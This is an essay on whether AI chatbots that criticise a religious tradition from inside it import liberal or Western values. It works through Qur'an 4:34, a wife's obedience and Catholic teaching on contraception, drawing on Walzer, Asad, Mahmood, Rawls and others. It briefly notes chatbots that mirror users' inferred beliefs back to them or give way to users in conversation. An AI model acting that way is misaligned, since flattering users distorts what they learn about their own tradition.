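# When an AI Model Voices Criticism from Inside a Tradition: Does It Import Liberal or Western Values?

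## What internal criticism of a tradition is and how a language model comes to voice it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words already there. People ask them what Islam permits, what the Catholic Church teaches, or what a Confucian owes a parent. Often they want the tradition's own answer, but a tradition is a community's continuing argument over its texts, practices and authorities, and its members disagree. Sometimes a model gives the position that most members hold. At other times it criticizes that position, in words that a member might use. Critics suspect that such criticism brings in outside values, chiefly liberal or Western ones. Others fear that a model will only repeat the majority view.

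### One question, three answers

Raihan Khan, a Muslim student in Kolkata, launched a chatbot called QuranGPT in 2023. Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand* reports that he once glimpsed users' questions during a software update, and one of them was "Can I beat my wife?" The chatbot urged discussion and nonviolence, and Khan was pleased with the reply.

Behind both questions lies verse 4:34 of the Qur'an. The scholar Kecia Ali, in an essay for Brandeis University's *Muslim Sexual Ethics*, translates it with three words left in Arabic, since any English equivalent would already take a side. Men are *qawwamun* in relation to women; righteous women are *qanitat*; and husbands who fear *nushuz* from their wives are to admonish them, abandon them in bed and strike them. Premodern commentators and jurists uniformly took *nushuz* to mean some kind of disobedience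 and the verse to permit striking, according to *The Bitter Lot of the Rebellious Wife*. (Permission is not advice, so QuranGPT's reply does not flatly contradict them.)

A mainstream answer to whether a wife must obey her husband might follow Firas Shaheen (2026), *Guidelines Governing a Wife's Obedience to Her Husband*, an article on the website of Jordan's official fatwa department. Shaheen, a mufti, writes that in the Hanafi school, one of the four Sunni schools of law, a wife must obey every lawful command that serves the marriage. She need not serve her husband's family, sell her house on his orders or run errands outside the home. In 20 of the 23 countries where Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* (2013) asked the question, at least half of Muslims said that a wife must always obey, though fewer than half agreed in most of the southern and eastern European countries surveyed.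 "Mainstream" can therefore mean either the authorised rule or the majority's belief, and the two differ.

A model could draw on Musawah's *Authority in Muslim Family Laws* (2024) for a reformist answer, one that asks the tradition to revise an inherited rule. Musawah, a movement for equality in Muslim family law, holds that jurists constructed the concept of a husband's authority over his wife (*qiwamah*) centuries ago and that it is not in the Qur'an. openDemocracy's *Men in charge* gives the textual argument. The word *qawwamun* appears only once in connection with marriage, in verse 4:34, whereas the words for the common good and for compassion and love appear several times. This raises the question of why jurists based marriage law on that verse.

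In a restorationist answer, the critic faults the present for laxity and calls for a return to an earlier, usually stricter, form of the tradition. Salafis, who take the first generations of Muslims as their model, offer many examples. Wagemakers's *Salafi Scholarly Views on Gender-Mixing (Ikhtilāṭ) in Saudi Arabia* describes scholars who teach that wives should obey their husbands, ask their permission and stay home instead of taking outside work. Many also reject any free mingling of unrelated men and women. Some seem to expect resistance from fellow Muslims and add warnings about where mingling leads to their proof texts.

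Real texts do not always fit these labels. Shaheen's mainstream article complains of feminist influence on Muslims and, as a restorationist would, sends readers back to "the earlier jurists". Two months before it appeared, Shaista Maqbool, who teaches Hanafi law in New York State, had used the same jurists to defend a much narrower rule. In MuslimMatters' *The Limits Of Obedience In Marriage* (2025), she confines a wife's duty to obey to two matters, sexual intimacy and permission to leave the house. She and Shaheen quote the same sentence from the sixteenth-century jurist Ibn Nujaym, which says that a wife owes obedience only in marriage and what follows from it. Shaheen takes "marriage" to cover whatever steadies the household. Maqbool rejects that kind of reading, arguing that jurists used the word, *nikah*, for sexual relations. She relies on the older jurists to reach a conclusion that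 gives wives more freedom.

### Criticism from inside

Maqbool, Musawah and the Salafi scholars all practise internal critique, which means judging present belief or practice by standards that the tradition already accepts. The best-known account of it is in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, lectures by the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1985) that became a book in 1987. Walzer contrasts two kinds of critic. One resembles an imperial judge in a colony, who applies "advanced" principles from some privileged place outside. The other, the connected critic, stands a little to the side of his society, at a distance "measured in inches". He argues with fellow members on local principles and wants their common enterprise to succeed. The judge may be a native who went to school in Paris or Oxford and came home to correct the locals. The connected critic may also have studied abroad, so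 long as he ties what he learned there to the local culture.

Walzer argues that a society's own standards can condemn it because rulers have to justify themselves to the ruled, and so make promises they will not keep. The French revolutionaries who proclaimed equality meant mainly equality before the law, but later radicals used the same word against capitalism. Borrowing from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, Walzer describes the critic's work as a change of weights, in which something secondary in the old creed becomes primary in the new one. The reformist case on marriage likewise treats compassion and the common good, which are already in the Qur'an, as central and verse 4:34 as marginal. Ali is sympathetic, but she writes that nobody can take all hierarchy out of the verse "without doing violence to the Qur'anic text itself".

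Walzer's discussion of John Locke bears directly on the charge that internal criticism imports liberal values. Locke wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration* in exile in Holland, a country already committed to toleration, and its conclusion is strongly liberal. But its central premise comes from Protestant theology, which holds that only sincere faith saves, so a magistrate who forces people to believe saves nobody. A critic's liberal conclusion or time abroad therefore does not prove that the critic argued from liberal premises.

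Internal critics of religious traditions are very often stricter than the people around them, so internal criticism does not lean liberal as a rule. Walzer's longest example is Amos, the Hebrew prophet of the eighth century BCE, who told Israel that it had broken a law it already knew. When the priest Amaziah confronted him, Amos spoke for religious tradition, while the priest could cite only reasons of state. The Hebrew word for repentance comes from a root meaning to turn back, and Walzer observes that every religious reformation claims to have recovered a lost or corrupted doctrine. He counts both the Roman moralist Cato, who looked backward, and Marx, who looked forward, as critics, and declines to say that either direction is better in general. Returning to the sources can also lead to a more lenient position. Wagemakers notes that the Salafi scholar Muhammad Nasir al-Din al-Albani went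 back to the Qur'an and the reports of the Prophet's words and deeds (hadith) and concluded that women need not cover their faces.

In *The Idea of an Anthropology of Islam*, the anthropologist Talal Asad (1986) explains why such quarrels are normal. He describes a tradition as a set of discourses that teach people the correct form and purpose of an established practice and link its past to its future. In Islam, these discourses start from the Qur'an and the hadith. People who teach a practice meet doubt and have to give reasons, so argument is a normal part of a tradition rather than a symptom of decay. Asad does not count everything Muslims say as part of an Islamic tradition. He thinks orthodoxy matters a great deal, but he defines it as a relationship of power to truth, which exists wherever Muslims are able to require correct practice and condemn incorrect practice. On this view, a position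 becomes mainstream partly because people find it persuasive and partly because some are able to enforce it. Asad adds that any representation of a living tradition can be challenged, even one that claims to be neutral. A chatbot that gives any of the three answers above without labelling it is therefore taking a position in the argument.

Not every Muslim scholar accepts this. An essay in Renovatio, the journal of Zaytuna, a Muslim college in California, reviews Asad alongside other academic theorists and remarks that none of them describes Islam in a way most Muslims in history would have accepted. The point has some force here, because it is awkward to settle what counts as inside a tradition with a definition that most insiders would reject.

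Walzer's connected critic is "one of us" and sometimes runs serious personal risks. A language model fits this part of Walzer's picture badly, because it belongs to no congregation and risks nothing. But Walzer does leave room for an outsider who enters imaginatively into local practices. How far a model's output resembles that outsider's criticism, or that of the judge from the imperial centre, depends a good deal on how people made the model.

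### How the answer gets made

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they repeatedly adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. The text includes fatwas, sermons, feminist commentary, newspaper reports and forum arguments. The model learns the patterns of all of them, so it can imitate a Hanafi jurist or a Musawah pamphlet on request. Values can enter at this stage because some languages and some sides of an argument have far more text online than others, and because developers filter what they collect. They can also enter through translation. A translator of the Qur'an who writes that men are "in charge of" women has already chosen a meaning for one of the words that Ali left in Arabic.

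After pretraining, a model only continues the text it is given. In post-training, developers turn it into something that answers questions, using sample answers and ratings from people or other models. If raters find the reformist answer kinder and score it higher, the model will shift towards that answer, even if nobody intended to favour a theological position. Some developers also write principles for the model's conduct and train it to follow them. Rules against encouraging domestic violence or about treating people as equals do not mention Islam, but both could affect which of the three answers a user sees. A rule about respecting religious authorities would probably make the mainstream answer more likely.

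After a model is trained, the operator, meaning whoever builds a product on it, writes standing instructions and may attach texts for the model to consult. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) surveys such products. QuranGPT focuses on the Qur'an but runs on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so OpenAI's training choices still shape it. Ansari Chat looks up passages from the Qur'an and hadith and gives them to the model with the user's question. HUMAIN Chat, from Saudi Arabia, uses a model trained on Arabic and Islamic texts, and WisQu serves Shia users with Shia law. The sources behind several others, including IslamicGPT, are undisclosed.

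Finally, the user has some influence on the answer. Asking "What does Islam say?" encourages a single verdict, while asking "What do Hanafi jurists say?" at least specifies a school. Ahmad warns that systems that adapt to a user's inferred beliefs may repeat those beliefs back to the user.

QuranGPT's advice against violence could have come from Qur'anic verses on mercy, modern Muslim commentary in the pretraining text, the preferences of OpenAI's raters, a safety rule, or Khan's own instructions. The reply might read the same in every case.

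### Liberal is not the same as Western

People who suspect that a model is importing outside values often call those values both "liberal" and "Western". A view is liberal if it gives priority to individual rights, autonomy and equality, and Western if it is typical of North America and Western Europe. The conservative movements in these regions are as Western as the liberal ones.

Liberal views are easy to find outside the West. In the Pew survey, 89% of Muslims in Tunisia, 85% in Morocco and 90% in Turkey said that a woman should decide whether to wear a veil in public. People who hold one liberal view don't necessarily hold others, and only 15% in Tunisia and in Morocco wanted sons and daughters to inherit equally. Some liberal views also appear in older law. Shaheen's conservative article affirms a wife's full control of her own property, which English common law denied most wives until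 the later nineteenth century.

Walzer gives the Bolsheviks' Marxism as an example of a Western import that was not liberal. They absorbed it in exile in Western Europe, brought it home to Russia, where it had no roots, and imposed it by force.

People also confuse "secular" with "liberal" and "Western." An answer can leave God out without being liberal or Western, and Locke's argument for toleration is liberal even though it appeals to God throughout.

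### The two worries

The worry about import is that believers may accept outside values because they are presented as the community's own. When a foreigner criticises a community, its members know to give the criticism less weight. Walzer says people do the same with criticism from enemies, even as they take it in. A reformist reading that uses the community's own vocabulary and cites its own verses doesn't prompt this caution. If the standard behind the reading came from a company's raters or from the bulk of English-language text, believers are being corrected from outside while they think they are listening to one of their own. A human scholar who did this would have teachers, a reputation and colleagues able to object. A chatbot lacks these checks, and it can give the same reading to millions of people in private.

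Muslims accused one another of importing Western values long before chatbots existed. Salafi scholars warn of "Westernisation", and openDemocracy's *Decoding the "DNA of Patriarchy" in Muslim family laws* describes jurists and other Muslims who denounce equality in marriage as alien. One reader of Maqbool's article conceded that her citations might be defensible but objected that its tone "closely mirrors modern feminist narratives".

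Religious leaders elsewhere have since turned to AI itself. The most prominent document is Pope Leo XIV's encyclical letter *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the letter in which Leo XIII applied Catholic teaching to industrial labour, and its stated theme is much broader than how chatbots describe religions. The day after its release, Elder Gerrit Gong of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints made a narrower complaint at a summit in Athens, warning that AI amplifies religious bias at scale, Religion News Service reported. Gong was presenting work by Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities, whose researchers object that models answer questions about grief and major life decisions in an "exclusively secular framing". All four universities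 are American, so their complaint is hardly with the West. It also concerns the absence of religion from answers, rather than models presenting outside values as a religion's own.

The other worry begins from Asad's point that a tradition consists of argument. If developers try to avoid importing outside values by training their models to report only the majority or official view, believers who ask what their religion teaches will stop meeting the minority opinions from which past changes came. Whoever holds authority at the moment will also gain a constant means of spreading their own view. Anyone in Amos's day who asked for the authorised position would have heard Amaziah's. Asad, writing long before chatbots, attributed widespread uniformity to modern techniques of communication, not to tradition.

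Ahmad raises this worry about Islamic chatbots. Classical jurists treated disagreement, *ikhtilaf*, as an expected and often fruitful result of sound reasoning, but most chatbots give one fluent answer, which can make legitimate disagreement look like consensus. Mark Graves, who directs the nonprofit AI and Faith, goes further and hopes that language models will loosen rigid orthodoxies. He told Scientific American that theology has produced little that is new in some 800 years. Ahmad proposes a more modest remedy, in which chatbots show several authoritative opinions and label each with its school. Someone would still have to decide which opinions count as authoritative, and whether Musawah's are among them.

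## The argument that a reformist reading can carry outside values

People who accuse a chatbot of "importing" liberal values into a religion may mean that the chatbot's reading came from outside the tradition (origin), that outsiders chose which of the tradition's own voices to amplify (selection), or that the reading persuades only someone who already holds outside values (warrant). Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

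When Thomas Aquinas used Aristotle, only the origin of the ideas was outside Christianity. Aristotle was a pagan, and much of his work reached thirteenth-century Paris with commentaries by Muslim philosophers. But no pagans were promoting him to Christians, and a friar could follow Aquinas's arguments without holding any pagan belief.

For selection, consider some advice from RAND, an American research organisation. Cheryl Benard (2003), in *Civil Democratic Islam*, urged the United States and its allies to encourage the Hanafi law school over others and to popularise its opinions, so as to weaken "backward Wahhabi-inspired religious rulings". Hanafi law took shape in eighth-century Iraq, and a Hanafi ruling convinces Hanafis on Hanafi grounds. A government that followed this advice would be choosing the voice, but the voice would say nothing foreign. (It might not say anything liberal either,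 since Shaheen's case for a wife's obedience is also Hanafi.)

A reading can also originate within a tradition and still lack justification. Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, a Sudanese thinker whom the British had jailed for his nationalism, taught that the Qur'an's earlier revelations, from Mecca, hold its permanent message of equality and freedom of belief. He held that the later ones, from Medina, including verse 4:34, suited the society of their time. Jurists had generally held that a later verse overrides an earlier one where the two conflict, and Taha reversed this rule. He developed his reading in Sudan without foreign sponsors, and the Sudanese government hanged him in 1985. A critic can still object that the reversal convinces only people who already rank equality above the established rule.

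When the speaker is a chatbot, claims about a reading's origin, selection and warrant each need a different kind of evidence. Historians of ideas can trace where the reading began. Selection depends on how the training text and the developers' choices make some existing readings more likely to appear than others, and nobody can see that in a single reply. Warrant depends on the argument, which a competent insider can judge from the transcript alone.

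### Amplification as a policy

Benard sorted Muslims into fundamentalists, traditionalists, modernists and secularists by their views on "marker issues". Her report's sections on key issues include one on whether husbands may beat their wives. She judged the modernists and secularists closest to the West in values and policies, but short of money, organisation and a public platform. She therefore recommended supporting the modernists first, by publishing their work at subsidised prices, putting their views into the Islamic education curriculum, and bringing their judgments on religious interpretation to a mass audience. She warned that open support could end up "discrediting the very groups and people we are seeking to help".

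Some of this selection had already begun. Benard quotes Joseph Montville's introduction to Abdulaziz Sachedina's *The Islamic Roots of Democratic Pluralism* (2001), a book that a Washington research centre funded. Montville wrote that Sachedina knew he "could highlight those parts of the Koran" that stress individual dignity and freedom of conscience. Benard observes that other authors were meanwhile finding quite different values in the Koran and publicising them energetically.

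A popular chatbot can do much of what Benard recommended without anyone adopting a policy. It presents modernist opinions to a mass audience, often for free, and users don't see a sponsor's name on them.

The anthropologist Saba Mahmood (2006) criticized Benard's report in *Secularism, Hermeneutics, and Empire*. She described an American "theological campaign" alongside the war on terror, including a White House programme called Muslim World Outreach that had as much as $1.3 billion. In her account, American analysts saw Muslims' interpretation of their religion, rather than militancy, as the core problem, and found allies in liberal Muslims who wanted something like the Protestant Reformation.

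Mahmood's subject was the assumptions about knowledge, history and language that reformers such as the Egyptian Nasr Hamid Abu Zayd and the Iranian Abdolkarim Soroush shared with the State Department, above all the assumption that enlightened religion differs from a backward and dangerous kind. Her argument was not a complaint about selection. In *Secular imperatives?* (The Immanent Frame, 2008), a reply to a critic, she also denied accusing the reformers of working for Washington. They opposed American aims in the region, she wrote, and did not see themselves as serving them.

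Mahmood illustrated this with the veil, which some Muslims understand as a divine command and others as a symbol of a woman's identity. She endorsed neither view, but she argued that they imply quite different relations between what a person does with her body and who she becomes. A chatbot might defend veiling as an expression of identity. A conservative might welcome that conclusion, but the chatbot would have replaced the reason many veiled women give with one that a secular reader finds easier to accept. If Mahmood is right, a researcher who only checks whether an answer reaches a liberal conclusion will miss some cases where a chatbot imports outside values.

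But her argument has a gap, because two parties can share an assumption without either having taken it from the other. An assumption the State Department likes may also have a long history among Muslims. Medieval commentators on the Qur'an had a genre, the "occasions of revelation", about when and why God sent down particular verses. That only partly answers Mahmood, because those commentators never doubted that the text was divine, whereas she had in mind reformers who treat the Qur'an as a historical text. But it does mean that a critic has to say which assumption is foreign and show that it is, because a reading's appeal to history isn't enough to show that it carries outside values.

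### "Westernised" as an accusation

The philosopher Uma Narayan, who grew up in India and taught in the United States, had by then explained why such charges deserve suspicion. In *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), she answers Indians who dismiss feminists like her as Westernised. She traces her feminism to her own home, where, long before she read any feminist theory, she watched her mother suffer under a mother-in-law's authority. Her mother complained of this treatment but also taught her daughter to submit to it.

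Narayan's most useful idea is selective labelling. Every society changes, and influential people tend to call the changes they dislike "Western" and treat the ones they like as compatible with tradition. Hindu nationalists who condemned feminism as foreign readily used television to spread their own message. On her account, whether an idea is called "Western" often depends on who has the power to apply the label and very little on where the idea came from.

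Conservative rules can also have foreign origins. France's civil code of 1804 required wives to obey their husbands. The historian Amira Sonbol has argued that Egypt's practice of sending the police to return a disobedient wife to her husband's house was a modern innovation influenced by European law. If so, a chatbot that reports the practice as ancient Islamic law is passing on a partly Western import, though few people would accuse it of doing so.

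Narayan's defence covers people who have lived under the practices they criticise, so it doesn't cover a language model. If a model accurately reports an argument made by Musawah or an Indian feminist, the defence still applies to the person who made it. But a criticism that the model composes itself in the same style lacks the personal experience that gave other members of the tradition much of their reason to take the critic seriously.

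### How a tradition can borrow

Even if a historian shows that a reading came from outside, a tradition can sometimes absorb it and remain itself, according to Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish-born philosopher and severe critic of liberalism. His *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) describes an "epistemological crisis", in which a tradition's own methods stop solving its problems and keep exposing new incoherence. New ideas can end the crisis if they solve the problems, explain why the tradition could not solve them before, and keep a fundamental continuity with the beliefs that had defined the tradition. If they do the first two but break the continuity, the tradition has lost to a rival, and MacIntyre thinks its members should be able to admit it.

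Aquinas is MacIntyre's great example of success, since he joined Aristotle's philosophy to Augustine's theology. Not everyone in the Church saw it that way at the time. In 1277, three years after Aquinas died, the bishop of Paris condemned 219 propositions, and some of them were close to positions that Aquinas had held. The pope made him a saint in 1323. Insiders needed about half a century to settle whether the borrowing belonged. (Catholic acceptance of religious freedom in 1965, for which the American Jesuit John Courtney Murray had argued, is a more recent candidate.)

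MacIntyre's conditions are hard to apply because insiders disagree about whether there is a crisis. Reformers think a permission to strike fits badly with the Qur'an's verses on love and compassion in marriage. Many jurists would reply that their predecessors dealt with the difficulty long ago by limiting the permission. A chatbot can also produce a new reading in seconds, before any member of the tradition has had a chance to test it, so it should not present that reading as something the tradition holds.

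Rejecting a belief only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Ibn Rushd (Averroes), a twelfth-century judge and philosopher, argued against this from inside Islam when he defended the study of Greek logic. He compared logic to the tool used in a ritual sacrifice. The sacrifice is valid if the tool meets the conditions, whether or not its owner was a Muslim.

But an argument's source matters when the listener can't check the argument herself. A user who reads no Arabic and asks a chatbot what a Qur'anic verb means is taking its word for the answer, so it is sensible to ask how the chatbot got it. Muslim scholars grade reports about the Prophet partly by the *isnad*, the chain of people who passed them on. Ahmad notes that chatbot answers come with no such transparent chain.

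Authority is a second exception. In many traditions a ruling has force partly because of who issues it, so even a good argument from a chatbot isn't a fatwa. Ahmad points out that a scholar who issues a ruling is accountable for it to the community and to God. With a chatbot, that responsibility is spread across developers, institutions and the people who assembled the data, so no one in particular has it.

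A model's choice of scholars can also mislead users, even if everything it says is true. A user who gets ten accurate accounts of reformist scholars and none of their opponents will badly misjudge what most scholars think.

### Arguing from premises one does not hold

Outsiders sometimes argue openly from a tradition's premises. The American philosopher John Rawls called this "reasoning from conjecture" in a 1997 essay. The speaker starts from what she believes to be someone else's basic doctrine and tries to show him that, despite what he might think, he can endorse a reasonable political conception on the basis of that doctrine. Rawls wanted citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies to support the same democratic institutions, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs, which he called an overlapping consensus.

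Rawls required that conjecture be "sincere and not manipulative", so the speaker has to explain her intentions openly and say that she does not assert the premises she is arguing from. A chatbot that begins "As Muslims, we" breaks this condition because it presents the premises as its own. It comes closer if it begins "If one accepts the Hanafi rule". Explaining intentions is harder, because the relevant intentions are those of the developers and the operator, and users rarely know what either wanted the model to do with religious questions.

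Micah Schwartzman's *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012) defends the practice against charges of insincerity and cultural imperialism, and against doubts about whether outsiders know enough to take part. The political philosophers Matthew Clayton and David Stevens think outsiders should mostly stay out of it, because a politician who wants to persuade believers to accept liberal principles faces a dilemma. If she pronounces on whether a religious doctrine is true, she alienates citizens who disagree. If she says only what would follow from the doctrine, she looks disingenuous, because everybody can see which conclusion she wants. They would leave the task to fellow believers, such as the Muslim legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im, a follower of Taha who argues for constitutional democracy from within Islamic law.

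Wong (2018), in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, replies that an outsider escapes the dilemma by disclosing her own beliefs and being truly willing to revise them, even if that means giving up liberalism. Wong's example is Bernie Sanders, a secular Jew, who spoke to about 12,000 people at the evangelical Liberty University in 2015. Sanders said that he was no theologian, then quoted Matthew and Amos against income inequality. Most of the students kept their conservative views, though a few told reporters that he had moved them. Clayton and Stevens accept that Sanders was sincere but answer that an audience can still take a sincere outsider to be biased, arrogant or ignorant. They add that the historical ties between Judaism and Christianity gave Sanders an advantage that a Muslim or an atheist would have lacked.

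Clayton and Stevens worry that believers will trust an honest outsider too little. A chatbot that writes in the tradition's own voice can lead them to trust an undeclared outsider too much. Sanders's audience knew he was a politician and knew his agenda, but nothing in a chatbot's reply gives believers that kind of information. Chatbots also have trouble meeting Wong's demand for open-mindedness. A model will often give way to a user during a conversation, but a mufti who out-argues it does not change what it will tell other users.

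The political theorist Andrew March has made the most thorough conjecture about Islam. In his Oxford thesis, *Islamic doctrines of citizenship in liberal democracies* (2006), he examines whether Muslims can, as Muslims, accept living in a non-Muslim democracy, be loyal to it, and treat non-Muslims as political equals. Islamic legal traditions have generally discouraged submission to non-Muslim rule, as March explains in *Islamic Foundations for a Social Contract in non-Muslim Liberal Democracies* (2007). He nonetheless found strong Islamic arguments for each of these demands, many of them in medieval legal works. March took his questions from Rawls and many of his answers from jurists who wrote before liberalism existed, so a single piece of reasoning can have mixed origins.

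In *Islam and Liberal Citizenship*, March followed rules that would suit a chatbot. According to Insight Turkey's review of the book, he preferred more orthodox sources and committed himself to transparency, sympathy and restraint. He first sets out the Islamic views that reject liberal citizenship, and then the case for it.

March also limits what liberals may ask for. *Reading Tariq Ramadan* (2007), his essay on the Swiss Muslim thinker, separates comprehensive liberalism, a way of life that prizes autonomy and the critical scrutiny of tradition, from political liberalism, only a set of terms for living together. A political liberal can insist that Muslims promote their morality at home without coercion, but should also expect some religious ways of life that reject full gender equality to survive. By this standard, a chatbot that tells a husband not to hit his wife stays within the basic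 terms of a liberal society. Telling a couple that their religion requires equal authority in marriage goes well beyond those terms, so the chatbot needs Islamic reasons strong enough to support that claim.

### Four checks for a single answer

These writers' arguments can be combined into four checks for a single chatbot reply, though none of the writers proposed such a test.

One check is attestation, meaning whether recognised insiders hold the reading. If they do, the model is reporting a position the user can look up; otherwise it is offering a conjecture and should say so. Who counts as "recognised" is contested because, as Asad argued, power helps decide who counts as orthodox. The model should therefore name the people, say what standing they have and with whom, and leave the user to judge. A reading can pass this check and still raise the worry about selection, because the reformers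 Benard wanted to promote were real Muslim scholars with real arguments.

Whether an answer uses the tradition's own rules of interpretation bears on whether its reading is warranted. In Sunni law, these rules cover Arabic usage, other Quranic verses, reports about the Prophet graded for reliability, consensus and analogy. Jurists also distinguish definitive from presumptive evidence. Ahmad warns that chatbots lose this distinction, so a disputed ruling, a weak report and a fabrication may all sound equally certain. People within the tradition also argue about method, as Taha's case shows, and an unusual method isn't necessarily foreign.

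A test of symmetry is whether the model would voice restorationist dissent as readily as reformist dissent. One answer can't show this, so the user has to ask a second question, identical except for its direction, and compare the two replies. If a model writes a fluent, well-cited critique for a Muslim who finds present marriage law too patriarchal, it should be able to write one for a Muslim who finds it too lax. Benard's programme would fail this test by design. So would a newspaper that calls for a "Muslim Martin Luther" and means a liberal. March remarks that the many Muslims who already resemble Luther are literal-minded zealots going back to the text, and that Western liberals want a Muslim John Locke.

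One test of a chatbot's answer is attribution, meaning whether it says whose reading it gives and how widely Muslims hold it. This is the nearest a chatbot can come to Rawls's sincerity condition. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, uses the term "interpretive misplacement" for the failure in which people treat a model's reading as the settled meaning of a text although it comes with no stated frame, defensible alternatives or sources. Razeghi's remedies include giving parallel interpretations and labeling each one. A label doesn't make a reading more authentic, but it restores the caution that people ordinarily apply to a view once they know whose it is.

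An answer could pass all four checks even if its ideas came from outside the tradition, such as from Paris or California. Ibn Rushd would not have objected to an outside origin. The checks also can't show which stage of a model's development produced a leaning. Finding that out requires experiments on the models themselves.

### The checks at work on verse 4:34

Suppose a user asks whether the Qur'an allows a husband to hit his wife. The dispute is largely about the meaning of one word, *wadribuhunna*, a command form of the verb *daraba*, which usually means "to strike".

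Classical commentators accepted the usual meaning and then restricted it. Al-Tabari, who died in 923, explained that the blow must not be severe, and he passed on a report that it should be with a toothstick or something like it. Commentators also said that a woman had complained that her husband slapped her, and that the Prophet was about to allow her to retaliate when the verse came down and prevented it. Putting the verse in its historical setting does not help the reformers here. Al-Shafi'i, after whom one of the four Sunni schools is named, permitted striking but thought it better to refrain. 'Ata' ibn Abi Rabah, a jurist in Mecca in the early eighth century, taught that a husband should show his anger but not hit, and the twelfth-century Andalusian judge Ibn al-'Arabi praised him for it.

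A chatbot therefore meets the tests of attestation and method if it replies that classical jurists permitted a husband to strike his wife as a last resort, without injuring her, and that several of them discouraged it. It distorts the record if it omits either point.

The best-known reformist readings come from two American Muslim women. Amina Wadud, in *Qur'an and Woman* (1992), noted that *daraba* has other senses in the Qur'an, such as setting an example, and that the verse does not use the separate, intensive form of the verb that Arabic has for repeated striking. She concluded that the verse restricted the violence of its time rather than permitting it. Laleh Bakhtiar went further in her translation, *The Sublime Quran* (2007), and rendered the word as "go away from them". She reasoned that since verse 2:231 forbids a husband who is divorcing his wife to hold on to her in order to harm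 her, the Qur'an would hardly let a husband harm a wife who stays married to him.

Bakhtiar's reading has some precedent in the work of the Saudi-born scholar AbdulHamid AbuSulayman, who had already argued that the word means separation. But no classical commentator is known to have read it that way, and there are serious linguistic objections. When *daraba* means "to go away", it normally takes a preposition, but in 4:34 it takes a direct object. A second instruction to leave would also add little, since husbands have just been told to leave their wives' beds. These objections do not depend on whether feminism is Western. Someone who accepts the translation despite them may be relying on the conviction that God could not have permitted striking. For Bakhtiar that conviction was religious, but a reader could also bring it from outside the tradition, and then the charge about warrant has some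 force.

The origin of Bakhtiar's translation is a poor guide to whether it carries outside values. She found the sense "go away" in the Arabic-English lexicon of Edward Lane, who was a Victorian Englishman but compiled it from medieval Arabic dictionaries.

Kecia Ali, herself a Muslim feminist, makes some of the sharpest criticisms of reformist arguments. She objects to interpreters who make difficult verses agree with equality by ignoring whatever does not fit. Even if one verb is retranslated, men are still *qawwamun* over women, and the verse still tells husbands what to do about their wives' conduct. Wadud and others stress that the Qur'an also uses the word *nushuz* of husbands, in verse 4:128. But the remedy there is a settlement between the couple, and the wife gets no power to admonish her husband or leave his bed. A model that draws on Wadud but not Ali will make the egalitarian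 case sound stronger than its own supporters consider it.

Wadud came to a similar conclusion about her earlier work. In *Inside the Gender Jihad* (2006), she wrote that after two decades of trying she could not interpret the difficulty away, and that she now said no to carrying out the verse literally. Her position is candid and easy for a chatbot to attribute. It is also the most open to the objection about warrant, because a Muslim who does not share her understanding of justice has little reason to depart from the verse's wording as she does.

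The Tunisian scholar Muhammad al-Tahir Ibn 'Ashur (d. 1973) gave a reformist answer that is much harder to dismiss as an import. He kept the usual meaning of the verb and the classical view that the verse gives a permission. Jurists commonly allow a ruler to restrict what is merely permitted when people abuse it. Ibn 'Ashur therefore wrote that if husbands could not be trusted to stay within the limits, the authorities might forbid them to strike their wives and punish those who did. He justified a legal ban on wife-beating with reasoning that a conservative jurist already accepts.

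Symmetry is hard to test on this verse. Most developers train their models not to encourage violence, so a model may refuse to write a restorationist defence of striking for reasons unrelated to theology. A fairer test would use a related topic, such as whether wives should work outside the home or whether unrelated men and women may mix. Even on 4:34, though, a model should be able to report the restorationist complaint that modern Muslims retranslate the verse out of embarrassment, because doing so doesn't encourage violence.

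The checks also separate advice from interpretation. A chatbot that tells a husband not to hit his wife, as QuranGPT did, is repeating advice that 'Ata' gave in Mecca some thirteen centuries ago, and that advice needs no modern theory to support it. If the chatbot adds that the verse never permitted striking, it sides with Bakhtiar against every known classical commentator, and it should tell the user so.

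## The argument that deferring to the mainstream freezes a tradition

The obvious way for a developer to keep outside values out of a model's religious answers is to train it to defer to the mainstream. The model would then state a tradition's accepted position and leave criticism to the tradition's members. But "mainstream" can mean what most members believe, what the authorities teach, or what the tradition held for most of its history, and the first two often differ.

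### Three answers from one church

These meanings lead to different answers on whether Catholics may use birth control. Large majorities of Catholics in the United States, Western Europe and Latin America find contraceptives morally acceptable, but the popes do not. In *Humanae Vitae* (1968), Paul VI rejected the pill and the condom, though he allowed couples with serious reasons to limit sex to the wife's infertile days. Augustine, whose teaching shaped Catholic thought on marriage for more than a thousand years, would not have allowed even that, and he attacked the Manichaean sect for recommending it. He also taught that spouses who seek sex for any reason except to conceive commit a minor sin.

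Suppose a married Catholic asks a chatbot whether she may avoid pregnancy by tracking her cycle or taking the pill. If the chatbot defers to the majority, it will say yes to both. If it defers to the popes, it will say yes to tracking, provided she and her husband have serious reasons, and no to the pill. If it defers to the older consensus, it will say no to both, which is a restorationist criticism of the pope.

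In a tradition with no single head like the pope, a developer who defers to authorities also has to choose them. Ahmad lists a chatbot from the United Arab Emirates' Fatwa Council that answers common questions from a fixed body of approved texts. Its answers can change only when officials change the texts.

### How the freezing would work

The argument that deference freezes a tradition applies most directly to a model that defers to the majority and leaves out dissent. A learner who asks such a model what her religion teaches hears one position and reasonably assumes it is the only one. When she later repeats it in a school essay, a sermon or a post, her readers, including any developer who collects the text to train the next model, treat it as further evidence of what the majority believes.

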